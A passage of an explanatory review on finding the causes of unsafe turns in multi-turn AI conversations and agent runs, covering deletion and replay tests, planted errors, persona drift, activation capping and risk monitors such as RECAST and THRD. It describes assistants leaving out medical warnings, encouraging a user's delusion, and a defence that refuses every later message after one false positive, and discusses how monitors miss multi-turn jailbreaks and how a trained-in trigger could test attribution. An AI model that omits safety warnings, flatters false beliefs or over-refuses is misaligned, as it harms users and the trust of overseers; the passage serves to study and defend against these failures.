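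Subramanian and colleagues ran deletion tests of the comprehensiveness kind. They deleted the 15 percent of the user's words that the probe scored highest, then reran the probe's own detector. The detector's estimated probability that the conversation was unsafe fell by 38.2 percentage points on average, and its verdict changed from unsafe to safe in 48.4 percent of the 182 unsafe test conversations. Deleting the same number of random words changed the verdict in 11.2 percent. This is good evidence that the words the probe scores highly affect its own verdicts. We can learn little from it about the assistant that wrote the unsafe reply, because the test did not involve that assistant.

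In one variant, the researchers kept the probe's choice of turns and how much to delete from each, but deleted randomly placed passages within those turns. The verdict still changed in 44.0 percent of cases, so choosing the right turns accounts for most of the effect. Deleting words from the user's last message alone changed only 2.2 percent of verdicts, so the probe evidently does more than identify the final request.

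The researchers also tested the deletions on two separate safety classifiers, using conversations from another collection. Deleting the marked words changed Llama Guard's classification in 50.6 percent of the conversations it had classified as unsafe, compared with 17.7 percent for random deletion. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 28.7 percent and 15.2 percent. The marked words therefore affect other classifiers too, though they affect ShieldGemma much less than Llama Guard.

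### Replays and human readers

In the most informative test, the researchers deleted the words and replayed each conversation from the first edited user turn, with the assistant generating new replies, three times with different random seeds. The deletion made the final reply safe in 84.3 percent of the cases where that reply was still unsafe when they replayed the conversation without edits.

Random deletion, the comparison in the earlier test of risky words, made 49.5 percent of conversations safe under the same judge. The probe's contribution is the difference of 34.8 points (95 percent interval, 24.2 to 45.5). When the researchers required every reply after the edit to be safe, not only the last, the figures were 55.8 percent for the probe and 27.4 percent for random deletion. The difference is still clear, but even with the probe, the assistant wrote something unsafe after the edit in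 more than four conversations out of ten.

Two human annotators also read all 182 unsafe test conversations and noted the user turns they considered essential to the outcome. They did not see the labels or each other's answers, and saw the probe's marks only after their answers were final. In 90.7 percent of conversations, they agreed on whether the outcome was unsafe. The probe's marks included at least one turn from each annotator's list in 116 of the 117 conversations that both judged at least partly unsafe. Random choices of the same number of turns did so 34.8 percent of the time.

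That is an impressive result for a tool meant to show auditors where to look. But it measures how sensible the marks seem to a careful reader. Replays are better evidence of the cause, because people who read a record can agree with each other and still be wrong about it.

### When good scores mislead

The 84.3 percent success rate covers only the conversations that failed again on replay. All 182 had been labelled unsafe, but when the researchers replayed them without edits, the judge used to build the labels rated only 99 of the final replies unsafe. A second judge, Gemma-4-31B, which was not used to build the collection, rated 51 unsafe. The success rate was 84.3 percent with either judge, which is reassuring, but the successes make up only about 46 percent of all 182 conversations with the first judge and 24 percent with the second. An auditor who quotes the success rate should also say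 how many failures recurred, and according to which judge.

The probe was less robust to rewording. The researchers paraphrased every user message, keeping its meaning, and compared the probe's marks with the original labels. Turn F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9 on the full set of labelled test conversations. The rankings of turns before and after paraphrasing had an average correlation of only 0.42. Paraphrasing might occasionally change which turn matters, but probably not this often. The probe seems to have learned, in part, how influential messages are phrased, and the phrasing in MTAG-Bench comes from a few language models.

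Its score for marking passages fell much less, from 91.4 to 88.0, but a score that high is easy to reach. In a closely related set of test conversations, 82.4 percent of the labelled characters counted as evidence. Marking every character there would give 82.4 percent precision and 100 percent recall, for an F1 of about 90.

Detection scores can also be a misleading guide to how well a probe explains unsafe conversations. When the researchers removed parts of the probe, the versions that scored higher on detection gave worse explanations.

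| Version of the probe (all figures in %) | Detection (average precision) | Turn F1 | Verdicts changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.5 | 61.9 | 48.4 |
| Turns processed separately | 97.5 | 50.6 | 17.0 |
| Trained for detection only | 96.3 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

The last row is unsurprising, because that version was not trained to mark turns. In the middle row, removing the network that relates turns to one another slightly improved detection, but deleting the marked words then had much less effect on the verdict. Apparently, a model can recognise an unsafe conversation from single messages without knowing how they fit together. Each version was trained only once, so the small differences in detection may be due to chance, but the differences in the other columns are too large to dismiss easily.

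An older problem with deletion scores is that a developer can greatly inflate a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing any of its predictions or explanations on ordinary text, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. The trick relies on the model distinguishing between an ordinary text, the marked passage alone, and the text left after that passage is removed. The model can then keep its prediction when it receives the marked passage and drop it when it receives the remainder, so both scores look excellent although the explanations are no better. Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a set of measures designed to resist such tricks, with a method that encodes the predicted label in which words it marks.

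Deleting 15 percent of the user's words from a conversation also produces unusual text, though nothing suggests that Subramanian and colleagues inflated their scores. When they replaced the words with blank spaces instead, 50.0 percent of verdicts changed, compared with 48.4 percent under deletion. This rules out the exact method of deletion as the explanation, but broken sentences could still have an effect, since both methods produce them. Replacing whole turns with fluent text would be a better check.

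The probe may also work less well outside its collection. Subramanian and colleagues tested its detector on MHJ, a set of conversations in which people tried to get past a model's safeguards. The detector caught 16.8 percent of them, compared with 35.2 percent for Llama Guard. They did not test the marks there, but a model that misses five out of six such conversations has probably not learned much about how people write them. On this evidence, MTAG-Probe does not yet meet Pakhomov and Nijkamp's condition of a representative test.

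### Only the user's turns

MTAG-Probe takes both user and assistant turns as input, but it can mark only user turns as influential. The labels also cover only user turns, because the researchers never replaced an assistant turn in the replays that produced them.

The probe therefore could not identify A3 in the tablets conversation, however well it worked. If it marked U5, a developer might write a filter for requests to stop medicine, but the assistant would still tell tired patients that their tablets were causing their tiredness.

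The restriction matters least in gradual compliance, where the user steers the conversation, although an early concession by the assistant can make the next one easier. It does the most harm in lost reliability and shared false beliefs, because the assistant's own words are part of the problem. Extending the method to assistant turns would require replaying conversations with the assistant's replies replaced, as Li and colleagues did on the piece-by-piece tasks, and then another round of training. The probe already computes a list c_t for every assistant turn, so most of the work would be producing the labels.

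### Finding the decisive step in an agent's log

Developers of AI agents also ask language models to read failed runs and identify which of the assistant's own steps caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Each log has a human-verified label for the decisive error, defined as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *AgenTracer* reported that leading reasoning models generally have an accuracy below 10 percent on this task.

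Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods with three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives the range across the three models for four of the methods.

| Method | Exact step (%) | Within one step (%) | Within three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 14.7–17.9 | 46.2–46.7 | 60.9–72.8 |
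| Check one step after another | 22.3–27.2 | 41.3–41.8 | 59.2–60.9 |
| Repeatedly halve the log | 31.5–37.5 | 44.6–49.5 | 60.9–64.7 |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7 | 55.4–57.1 | 69.0–71.7 |

DeFA has a language model draw a dependence graph of the log, list the suspicious steps, and trace how each one affected later steps. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer that they had five films in common. The right answer was six. The table listed the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the second agent had left it out of the comparison. The graph connects the three steps, and comparing the first two shows that the mistake came at step 16.

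The simplest method, reading the whole log at once, seems to work better than its exact score implies. It found the exact step in about one run out of six but came within one step in nearly half (middle column of the table). In many runs the model found the right place but named a neighbouring step, perhaps because it miscounted. An error of one step makes little difference for a developer who is going to read that part of the log anyway, but it could matter a lot for an automatic repair tool.

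Mistakes are harder to find in longer runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find the first mistake in runs of software and computer-use agents. The best results were 26.8 percent on software tasks and 32.3 percent on computer use. Larger models did no better, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained on human labels for such runs did. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) collected 1,140 failures in which the decisive step typically came 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method tested found the decisive step in 13.2 percent of runs, and the paper's own method found it in 24.1 percent.

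All three benchmarks rely on people reading the logs. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well about where the first mistake was (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But Shen and colleagues found that the first mistakes marked by language models rarely fell on the step where the chance of success dropped most, and nobody has shown that human labels would do much better. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) also points out that many commercial models hide their reasoning, so the real error may occur in reasoning that the log leaves out and show up only several steps later.

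### Planting a cause

An experimenter who causes a failure on purpose knows where it began without needing a reader to identify the step. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failures made this way. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error there, and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the run now fails.

The requirement that the run fails matters because many errors are harmless. In an experiment reported in *VERSE* (2026), 35.7 percent of 3,868 single errors planted in successful runs caused a failure. Errors in tool calls, logic and file edits caused failure in 44 to 50 percent of runs, but errors in the context given to the agent caused it in only 6.7 percent. Planting two errors in the same run caused failure in 81.0 percent of runs.

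Language models score far higher on these planted errors. In tests by Deng and colleagues on 300 of the text runs, models that read the whole log at once found the exact step 68.3 to 71.7 percent of the time, roughly four times as often as on Who&When, and DeFA reached 80.3 percent with its best model. Part of the gap may come from cleaner labels, since a planted error has a known position. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planting an error also leaves traces, a less welcome explanation for the gap.

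A simple classifier, trained to look at the words of one step at a time without comparing steps, found the planted error in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text-based games and in 95.2 percent of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1 read the whole run and found the error in 58.8 percent of the first agent's runs. That agent's written reasoning also stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time.

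Judge models trained on such data learn to detect the trace. Xu and Gao trained two open models on the game-playing runs, and both scored above 99 percent. When the researchers then filled in plausible reasoning after the error, which removed the trace but left the error in place, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of models without this training fell by at most 9 points.

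Planted errors can also favour the wrong method. A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with natural ones that agents made themselves. A word classifier and GPT-4.1 each located 50.3 percent of the failures overall. The classifier located 65.7 percent of the planted errors and 20.0 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1 and 54.5 percent. With a larger share of natural errors in the test, GPT-4.1 would have scored higher than the classifier. The kinds of task also differed between the two groups, which may explain some of the contrast.

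The same suspicion applies to MTAG-Bench, where language models wrote the users' messages to pursue an unsafe aim. Much like Xu and Gao's classifier, one version of the probe scores each user turn without access to the others. It still reached a turn F1 of 50.6, compared with 61.9 for the full probe. A probe can therefore get much of its score on the benchmark from single messages, even though the failures are supposed to depend on the whole conversation.

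In dialogue, a developer could plant a known cause of failure in an assistant turn. Suppose replays of the tablets conversation with a cautious A3 nearly always end in a plan that includes a warning. The developer replaces that A3 with the one that blames the tablets, changes nothing else, and lets the conversation continue. If the warning now usually disappears, the swap caused the change, and a method given only the failed version should mark A3 as influential. This test would show whether saliency maps, recursive traces and judge models can find an influential assistant turn at all, which the labels of MTAG-Bench cannot show.

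The developer would also need decoys, such as an A3 that makes an equally dubious claim about something else and leaves the warning in place. A method that marks decoys as often as real causes is responding to how bad a turn looks. To avoid the traces that Xu and Gao found, the developer could have the model under test write both versions of A3, selecting from many samples instead of composing the text.

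A stricter test would train a known cause of failure into the model. For example, a developer could train an assistant to leave out warnings whenever the user has mentioned a garden earlier in the conversation. No reader would suspect the garden, so a method that marks it must be picking up something about how the model works. A judge model that only reads the transcript would probably choose a more plausible turn and be wrong. However, a trained-in trigger has a clearer effect than most natural causes, so a method could find the garden every time and still miss the sympathetic remark in A2, whose effect stays small until A3 changes as well.

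## Measuring drift and risk turn by turn

The methods described so far start from a failure and work back to its causes. A developer can also start at the beginning of a conversation, compute a number after each reply, and plot the results as a curve. A step in the curve is a large change from one reply to the next. A slope is a series of small changes in the same direction, and a recovery is a return toward the starting level.

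Shen and colleagues already produce such a curve for an agent's chance of success by restarting failed runs, but they used hundreds of restarts per run. Other quantities take little enough computation to measure during a conversation, but they are only proxies for the chance of failure and may change when that chance does not.

### Distance from the model's usual character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measure persona drift from a model's activations. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction to measure along as follows:

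1. Tell the model to play one of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or an oracle. Use five different system prompts per character and ask the same 240 questions under each, which gives 1,200 answers.
2. Have a judge model discard the answers that don't fit the character, and average the activations over all the tokens of the rest. Call the average for character k x̄_k.
3. Do the same for the model's ordinary answers to those questions, to get x̄_0.
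4. Subtract the average over all K characters from the ordinary average.

v = x̄_0 − (1/K) · Σ_k x̄_k

The direction v is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on the axis is the dot product of v with the reply's average activation. A high value means the model's state resembles its usual state as an assistant, and a low value means it resembles that of a model playing someone else.

The axis seems to reflect a real feature of these models. It lies close to the direction along which the characters differ most, and that direction orders them in nearly the same way in all three models. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be a person or some other entity.

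To track drift across turns, the researchers had a frontier model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, and it appeared with three different models playing the user.

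These curves are averages, so they can decline gradually even when each conversation changes abruptly. If ten conversations each drop from 1 to 0 in a single step, one conversation per turn, their average falls by 0.1 per turn over ten turns. An auditor who wants to explain a particular failure therefore needs the curve for that conversation.

One individual curve includes a recovery. The first message told Qwen to play a dealer in inside information, and Qwen's position started far from the assistant end. The position fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After the position returned to the normal range, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered earlier ones.

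### Does drift accumulate?

Lu and colleagues also studied what moves a model along the axis. They embedded 15,000 user messages per model and used a regression to predict the position of the next reply from the message alone. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends most on the latest user message, rather than on its previous position.

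If so, much of the apparent accumulation in the model may come from changes in what the user writes. A curve will slope if each message is a little more personal than the last, and the slope could end as soon as the user asks about a spreadsheet. The earlier turns would still matter, because the user wrote each message in response to the previous replies. A user and a model could build up a false belief together in this way, with the model reacting mainly to the latest message and the user growing more certain each time.

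The regression is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The messages came from all four subjects, so the regression could do well just by separating coding questions from confessions. That would not explain why a late reply in a therapy-like conversation is further from the assistant end than an early one. The low figure for change is also unsurprising, since change depends on both the previous message and the latest, and the regression had only the latest. A better test would send the same message at turn 2 and at turn 12 of a conversation and compare the positions of the replies.

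### Limiting the movement

A position on the axis is useful to an auditor only if it is related to bad behaviour. In one experiment, researchers first asked the model to play a character and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude), and characters at similar distances could differ in how harmful their answers were. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

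Next, the researchers stopped the model from moving too far. Their method, activation capping, changes the activation h at each token to

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v has length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3v, which brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their character data, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

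Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. But this figure comes from prompts that tell the model at the start to adopt a harmful persona, so it does not measure gradual drift. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the best setting, which may make the result look a little better than it would on new ones.

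For drifting conversations, the evidence is a few case studies, which Lu and colleagues replayed with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen, and Qwen encouraged them even after they mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, Qwen stayed measured and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. The result is promising, but the researchers did not test frontier models or models that reason before replying.

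The axis could also miss a failure that does not involve a change of character. In U4 and U5 of the tablets conversation, the user asks for general information and then a plan. Practical requests like these tend to keep a model near the assistant end. The curve might dip at A3, after the user's personal story, and then recover in the same turn that the assistant writes the plan without a warning.

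### Distance from a reference model

A second kind of curve compares the model's behaviour with that of another model. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, give a test model and a reference model the same conversation and compare the probabilities they assign to the next tokens. If q_t is the test model's distribution at turn t and p_t is the reference model's, the distance is

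D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) · log [ q_t(y) / p_t(y) ]

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test model's word probabilities and the reference model's, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the test model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the reference gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. The reference was GPT-4.1, which also received the user's original goal.

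The researchers used two kinds of task. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a text as three bullet points in a formal tone while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. The other came from a customer service benchmark covering a shop and an airline, where the tested models played the customer and could drift from the customer's goal.

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a level instead of growing without limit. They describe it by

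D_(t+1) = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g_t is the systematic tendency to drift or return, η_t is random variation, and δ_t is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. To estimate the level, they fit a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b · D_t

If b is negative, large divergences tend to shrink and small ones to grow. The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b, which the researchers call the equilibrium. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal also rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

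The negative slope is poor evidence of a force that pulls the model back. Suppose the divergence rises by a fixed amount each turn without limit, and each measurement has some random error. A value that is high by chance will usually be followed by a smaller one, so b comes out negative, and −a/b gives an equilibrium that doesn't exist. The raw curves are better evidence, because they stayed within a fairly narrow band. But these conversations lasted only about ten turns, while OpenAI's warning about safeguards concerned many messages over a long period.

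The benefit of reminders is easier to accept, because the researchers compared conversations with and without them. It also fits the gains that Laban and colleagues found when the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every step. But drift resumed after the reminder in some of Dongre and colleagues' runs.

Divergence can be low even when a reply is bad, because both models read the same transcript, including any earlier mistakes. If GPT-4.1 would also leave out the warning after reading A3, the divergence at A5 could be close to zero. A developer who suspects that earlier replies caused the failure could remove them from the reference model's transcript, but then some of the divergence would come from the missing text.

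### Adding up risk

Developers who mainly want to stop harmful conversations can have a language model score the risk at each turn. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine a score for the current message with two judgements about what came before:

F_i = R_i + (1 − (R_i − 1)/4) · √(α·H² + β·E²)

R_i is the risk of the current message, from 1 to 5. H equals a fixed amount γ if a judge model detects harmful intent in the earlier conversation, and 0 otherwise. E equals γ if a judge classifies the previous reply as something that might help someone do harm. The weights α and β set how much each judgement counts.

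With invented values of α = β = 0.5 and γ = 2, a message with a risk of 2 scores 2 after a harmless history, but 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 if both judgements are unfavourable. For a message with a risk of 5, the second term disappears because the message is risky enough by itself.

The score also gets a penalty if F_(i−2) ≤ F_(i−1) ≤ F_i. This rule is meant to catch gradual escalation, but as written it also applies when the score stays flat. If the total passes an upper threshold, the assistant refuses that message and every later one. Ma, Xu and colleagues reason that anything an attacker sends later probably continues the same attack.

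That makes recovery impossible, however ordinary the later messages are. Most of the method's false positives come from single words, such as "kill" when a user asks how to kill a computer process. Under this rule, one such false positive could end a programmer's whole session.

Test results for the method differ widely. In the original experiments, it reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to between 0.2 and 4.0 percent. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the same method in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* and measured an average success rate of 45.7 percent, compared with 71.5 percent without any defence. Even for the same attack method on Llama-3-8B, the original team reported less than 2 percent and Lin, Qian and colleagues reported 45.9 percent. The two teams used partly different harmful requests, but that seems unlikely to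 explain such a large gap. Developers would have to test such a method on their own conversations before relying on it.

### Predicting the time to failure

Lin and colleagues' own system, RECAST, predicts how soon a conversation will become unsafe. (It has no connection with the *ReCast* paper on planted errors.) It treats each user message and its reply as one unit, called an exchange here, and reads only the text. After exchange t, it outputs four probabilities:

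π_t = [ π_t(1), π_t(2), π_t(3), π_t(>3) ]

The first three are the chances that the first unsafe reply comes exactly one, two or three exchanges later. The last is the chance that it comes later than that or never. The risk score is the sum of the first three:

R_t = π_t(1) + π_t(2) + π_t(3) = 1 − π_t(>3)

The system raises an alarm when R_t passes a threshold. To compute the probabilities, it summarizes the recent and older exchanges separately, then combines the two summaries so that it can respond to information that matters only in combination. It also uses the changes in these summaries since the previous exchange.

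In one example, a user first asks general questions about car theft and how owners can prevent it. After the fourth exchange, RECAST predicts no failure within the next three exchanges with a probability of 0.898. The fifth message asks about gaps between the protections, and that probability falls to 0.150. RECAST now gives a probability of 0.413 to failure in two exchanges and 0.420 to failure in three. The failure comes after two. In a matching conversation that stays on prevention, the probability of no failure within three exchanges remains at 0.995.

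Lin and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, to train the system. On average, it warned of 88.3 percent of failures, 2.41 exchanges ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3 percent of harmless conversations. A plain sequence model of the same size warned of 87.4 percent of failures but raised false alarms in 17.9 percent of harmless conversations. The more elaborate design therefore helps mostly by reducing false alarms.

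The system was much less effective against live attacks. When the researchers ended each conversation at the first alarm, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71.5 to 45.9 percent. The alarm stopped only about 36 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded, although a system that warned of 88.3 percent of them should have stopped nearly all. The reduction was 41 percent for kinds of attack in the training data and 32 percent for other kinds, so unfamiliar attacks explain only part of the gap.

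### False alarms when failures are rare

Even with the better figures, false alarms could make RECAST hard to use in practice. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that trigger an alarm at any point. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations fails. In a million conversations, RECAST would correctly warn of 883 of the 1,000 failures, but it would also raise an alarm in 12.3 percent of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 122,877 of them.

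122,877 / 883 ≈ 139

There would be about 139 false alarms for each true one. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

| Conversations that fail | False alarms per true alarm | Share of alarms that are true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.14 | 87.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 44.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 139 | 0.7 |

The first row matches the balance of the training collection, and at that balance RECAST looks very reliable. At the failure rate in the last row, an auditor would read about 140 flagged conversations to find one real failure. For half the alarms to be true at that failure rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09 percent.

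The real ratio could be better, because Lin and colleagues made their harmless conversations resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible, and ordinary chats about recipes or homework would probably cause fewer false alarms. It could also be worse for long conversations, because the false alarm rate rises from 5.3 percent for conversations of up to three exchanges to 19.3 percent for those of eight or more. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, the detection rates for each length imply about 67 false alarms per true alarm in the short conversations and about 207 in the long ones. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the false alarm rate from 18.6 to 9.8 percent, which is still far too high for rare failures.

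A false alarm does little harm if the assistant responds by checking its next reply more carefully. But at these rates, ending the conversation or calling in a human reviewer would be hard to justify.

### A formula for the tipping point

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, the physicists Johnson and Huo (2026) of George Washington University derive a formula for how many acceptable outputs a model will produce before it switches to unacceptable ones. It builds on their formula in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) for a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of attention weights.

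They represent the meaning of each piece of text as a vector taken from one of the model's last layers. B is the average vector of six acceptable phrases, such as ones saying that the Earth is round, and D is the average of six unacceptable ones. P_1, P_2 and so on are the vectors of the conversation so far. Attention blends the earlier vectors into one, and the next output is good or bad depending on whether the blend has the larger dot product with B or with D. Treating the whole network as a single attention head gives

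n* = Σ_i (P_i·B − P_i·D) · exp(P_i·B / T) / [ (B·D − B·B) · exp(B·B / T) ]

The result, rounded up, is the number of good outputs before the first bad one. The numerator is the margin by which the conversation so far favours good outputs. The denominator is how much of that margin each new good output uses up. A good output uses up margin when B has a larger dot product with D than with itself, which happens when D points in a similar direction to B and is longer. Otherwise, the denominator is negative and the model can keep producing good outputs indefinitely. T is a constant that depends on the model's design.

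The paper illustrates the formula using two-dimensional vectors, with A = (0.4, −0.3) for the prompt, B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). With T set to 1, each good output uses up 0.152. The table shows the effect of inserting other content, C, twice between two copies of the prompt.

| Conversation so far | Margin | Good outputs before tipping |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.303 | 2 |
| A, C, C, A with C = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.021 | 1 |
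| A, C, C, A with C = (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.507 | 4 |

Content that points toward D makes the tipping point come earlier, and content that points away from D makes it come later. The formula gives every earlier piece of text a definite contribution, which would make it attractive as an explanation. But it only adds these contributions together, so it cannot represent a case like the tablets conversation, where the effect of A2 depends on A3.

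The order of the earlier items also doesn't affect the sum, which is a problem because order is central to the researchers' best-known example. They asked GPT-2 about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, the answers were acceptable when the question about vaccines came first and worrying when it came last. Reordering the questions changes which text comes before each one, so the formula can account for some of this effect, but not all of it.

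In a February 2026 preprint, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on 18 combinations of model and prompt, using six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Excluding two cases that were too close to call, the formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16. Across all 18, it was right in 16, compared with 13 for always predicting immediate tipping. A method with a 13 in 18 chance of being right on each case would get at least 16 right about 9 percent of the time. Only five cases did not tip at once, so there is little evidence about delayed tipping, the kind that matters most for long conversations.

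The version published in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026 adds a seventh model. According to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*, the formula correctly predicted whether a model would tip immediately, later or never in 19 of 21 cases. It works less well when several kinds of answer compete, or when the meaning depends on a word like "not". For example, "The Earth is not flat" has a vector close to those of the unacceptable answers, although it is correct.

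The models come from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which are several years old and have no safety training. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the approach is "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He also objected that it ignores safety training, according to UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*. Johnson replied that advanced systems work on the same mechanical principles. A related paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), claims good agreement for models of up to 12 billion parameters.

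For commercial chatbots, the evidence is indirect. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, 53 percent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts were harmful. Johnson and Huo argue that the pattern of these responses fits their formula, partly because harmful answers tended to grow more severe. Many other explanations would also account for that, and nobody outside OpenAI can compute the vectors. Johnson and Huo concede that safety training could remove the tipping point for some subjects. For now, the formula is a hypothesis about small models without safeguards, such as those that run offline on phones.

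### From a step in the curve to its cause

Suppose one of these curves changes sharply between A2 and A3 in the tablets conversation. The developer now knows where to look but not what caused the change, because two messages arrived between the measurements. The cause may be the user's report of feeling better (U3), the assistant's verdict on the tablets (A3), or simply the change of subject. The curve may also stay flat at A2 even though A2 makes a difference once a developer replaces A3.

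Lin and colleagues tried to explain a step in the car theft conversation by removing earlier exchanges. The risk score after the fifth exchange fell from 0.850 to 0.125 without the second exchange, to 0.004 without the third, and to 0.228 without the fourth. The warning evidently depended on the combination of exchanges. This explains why RECAST raised an alarm, but that may have little to do with why the assistant later gave an unsafe answer.

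Activation capping comes closer to showing a cause, because it changes the assistant's internal state and the behaviour changes too. This is evidence that the model's position on the axis matters, but it doesn't identify the turn that moved the model there. To find that turn, the developer has to replace U3 and A3 separately, replay the conversation each time, and record both the curve and the failure rate. If replacing A3 prevents the failure but doesn't change the curve, the curve was tracking something other than what caused the failure.

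## Risky patterns across many conversations

Replaying the tablets conversation can show whether A2 and A3 led the assistant to leave out its warning. To learn whether other conversations go wrong in the same way, a developer has to search many of them for the same sequence of steps, such as agreement from the assistant followed by a riskier message from the user.

### From messages to counts

The usual method has five steps:

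1. Define a set of codes. A code is a label for something a message does, such as "the assistant affirms the user's view", with a written rule and examples of messages that do and don't fit.
2. Label every message. People typically label a sample, and a language model labels the rest.
3. Check that the labellers agree.
4. Count how often each code follows each other code.
5. Make the same counts in conversations that did not fail.

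Simple percentages overstate agreement when a code is rare. Suppose two labellers each apply a code to 10 percent of messages and agree on 90 percent of all messages. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

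which here gives 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

The fifth step is easy to skip because people usually collect conversations that went wrong. If assistants affirm users just as often in harmless conversations, affirmation alone can't explain the failures.

Even a clear difference in the counts can mislead. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 assistant replies and the user messages that follow them. Riskier messages follow 30 percent of the affirming replies (120 of 400) and 10 percent of the others (60 of 600), so affirmation seems to triple the risk. The table splits these invented counts by whether the user was already convinced of a false belief.

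| Users | Affirming replies | Riskier message next | Other replies | Riskier message next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already convinced | 200 | 110 (55%) | 60 | 33 (55%) |
| Not convinced | 200 | 10 (5%) | 540 | 27 (5%) |
| All | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |

Within each group, affirmation makes no difference. The threefold ratio arises because convinced users send more risky messages and also receive more affirmation, perhaps because they state their views more forcefully. Training the assistant to affirm less would therefore prevent none of these messages.

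Comparing replies to the same user, or to equally forceful messages, would reduce this problem. But users differ in ways a transcript doesn't record, such as how well they slept. To find out whether affirmation has an effect, the developer has to change the replies, as in the replays described earlier. The developer can still use the counts to choose which replies to change.

### Conversations between people

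Researchers developed much of this approach on conversations between people. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied discussions among Wikipedia editors that began politely and ended in a personal attack. They paired each one with a discussion from the same page that stayed civil, then compared the opening messages. Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common in the discussions that later turned hostile. Some subjects provoke more hostility than others, and pairing discussions from the same page removes much of that effect.

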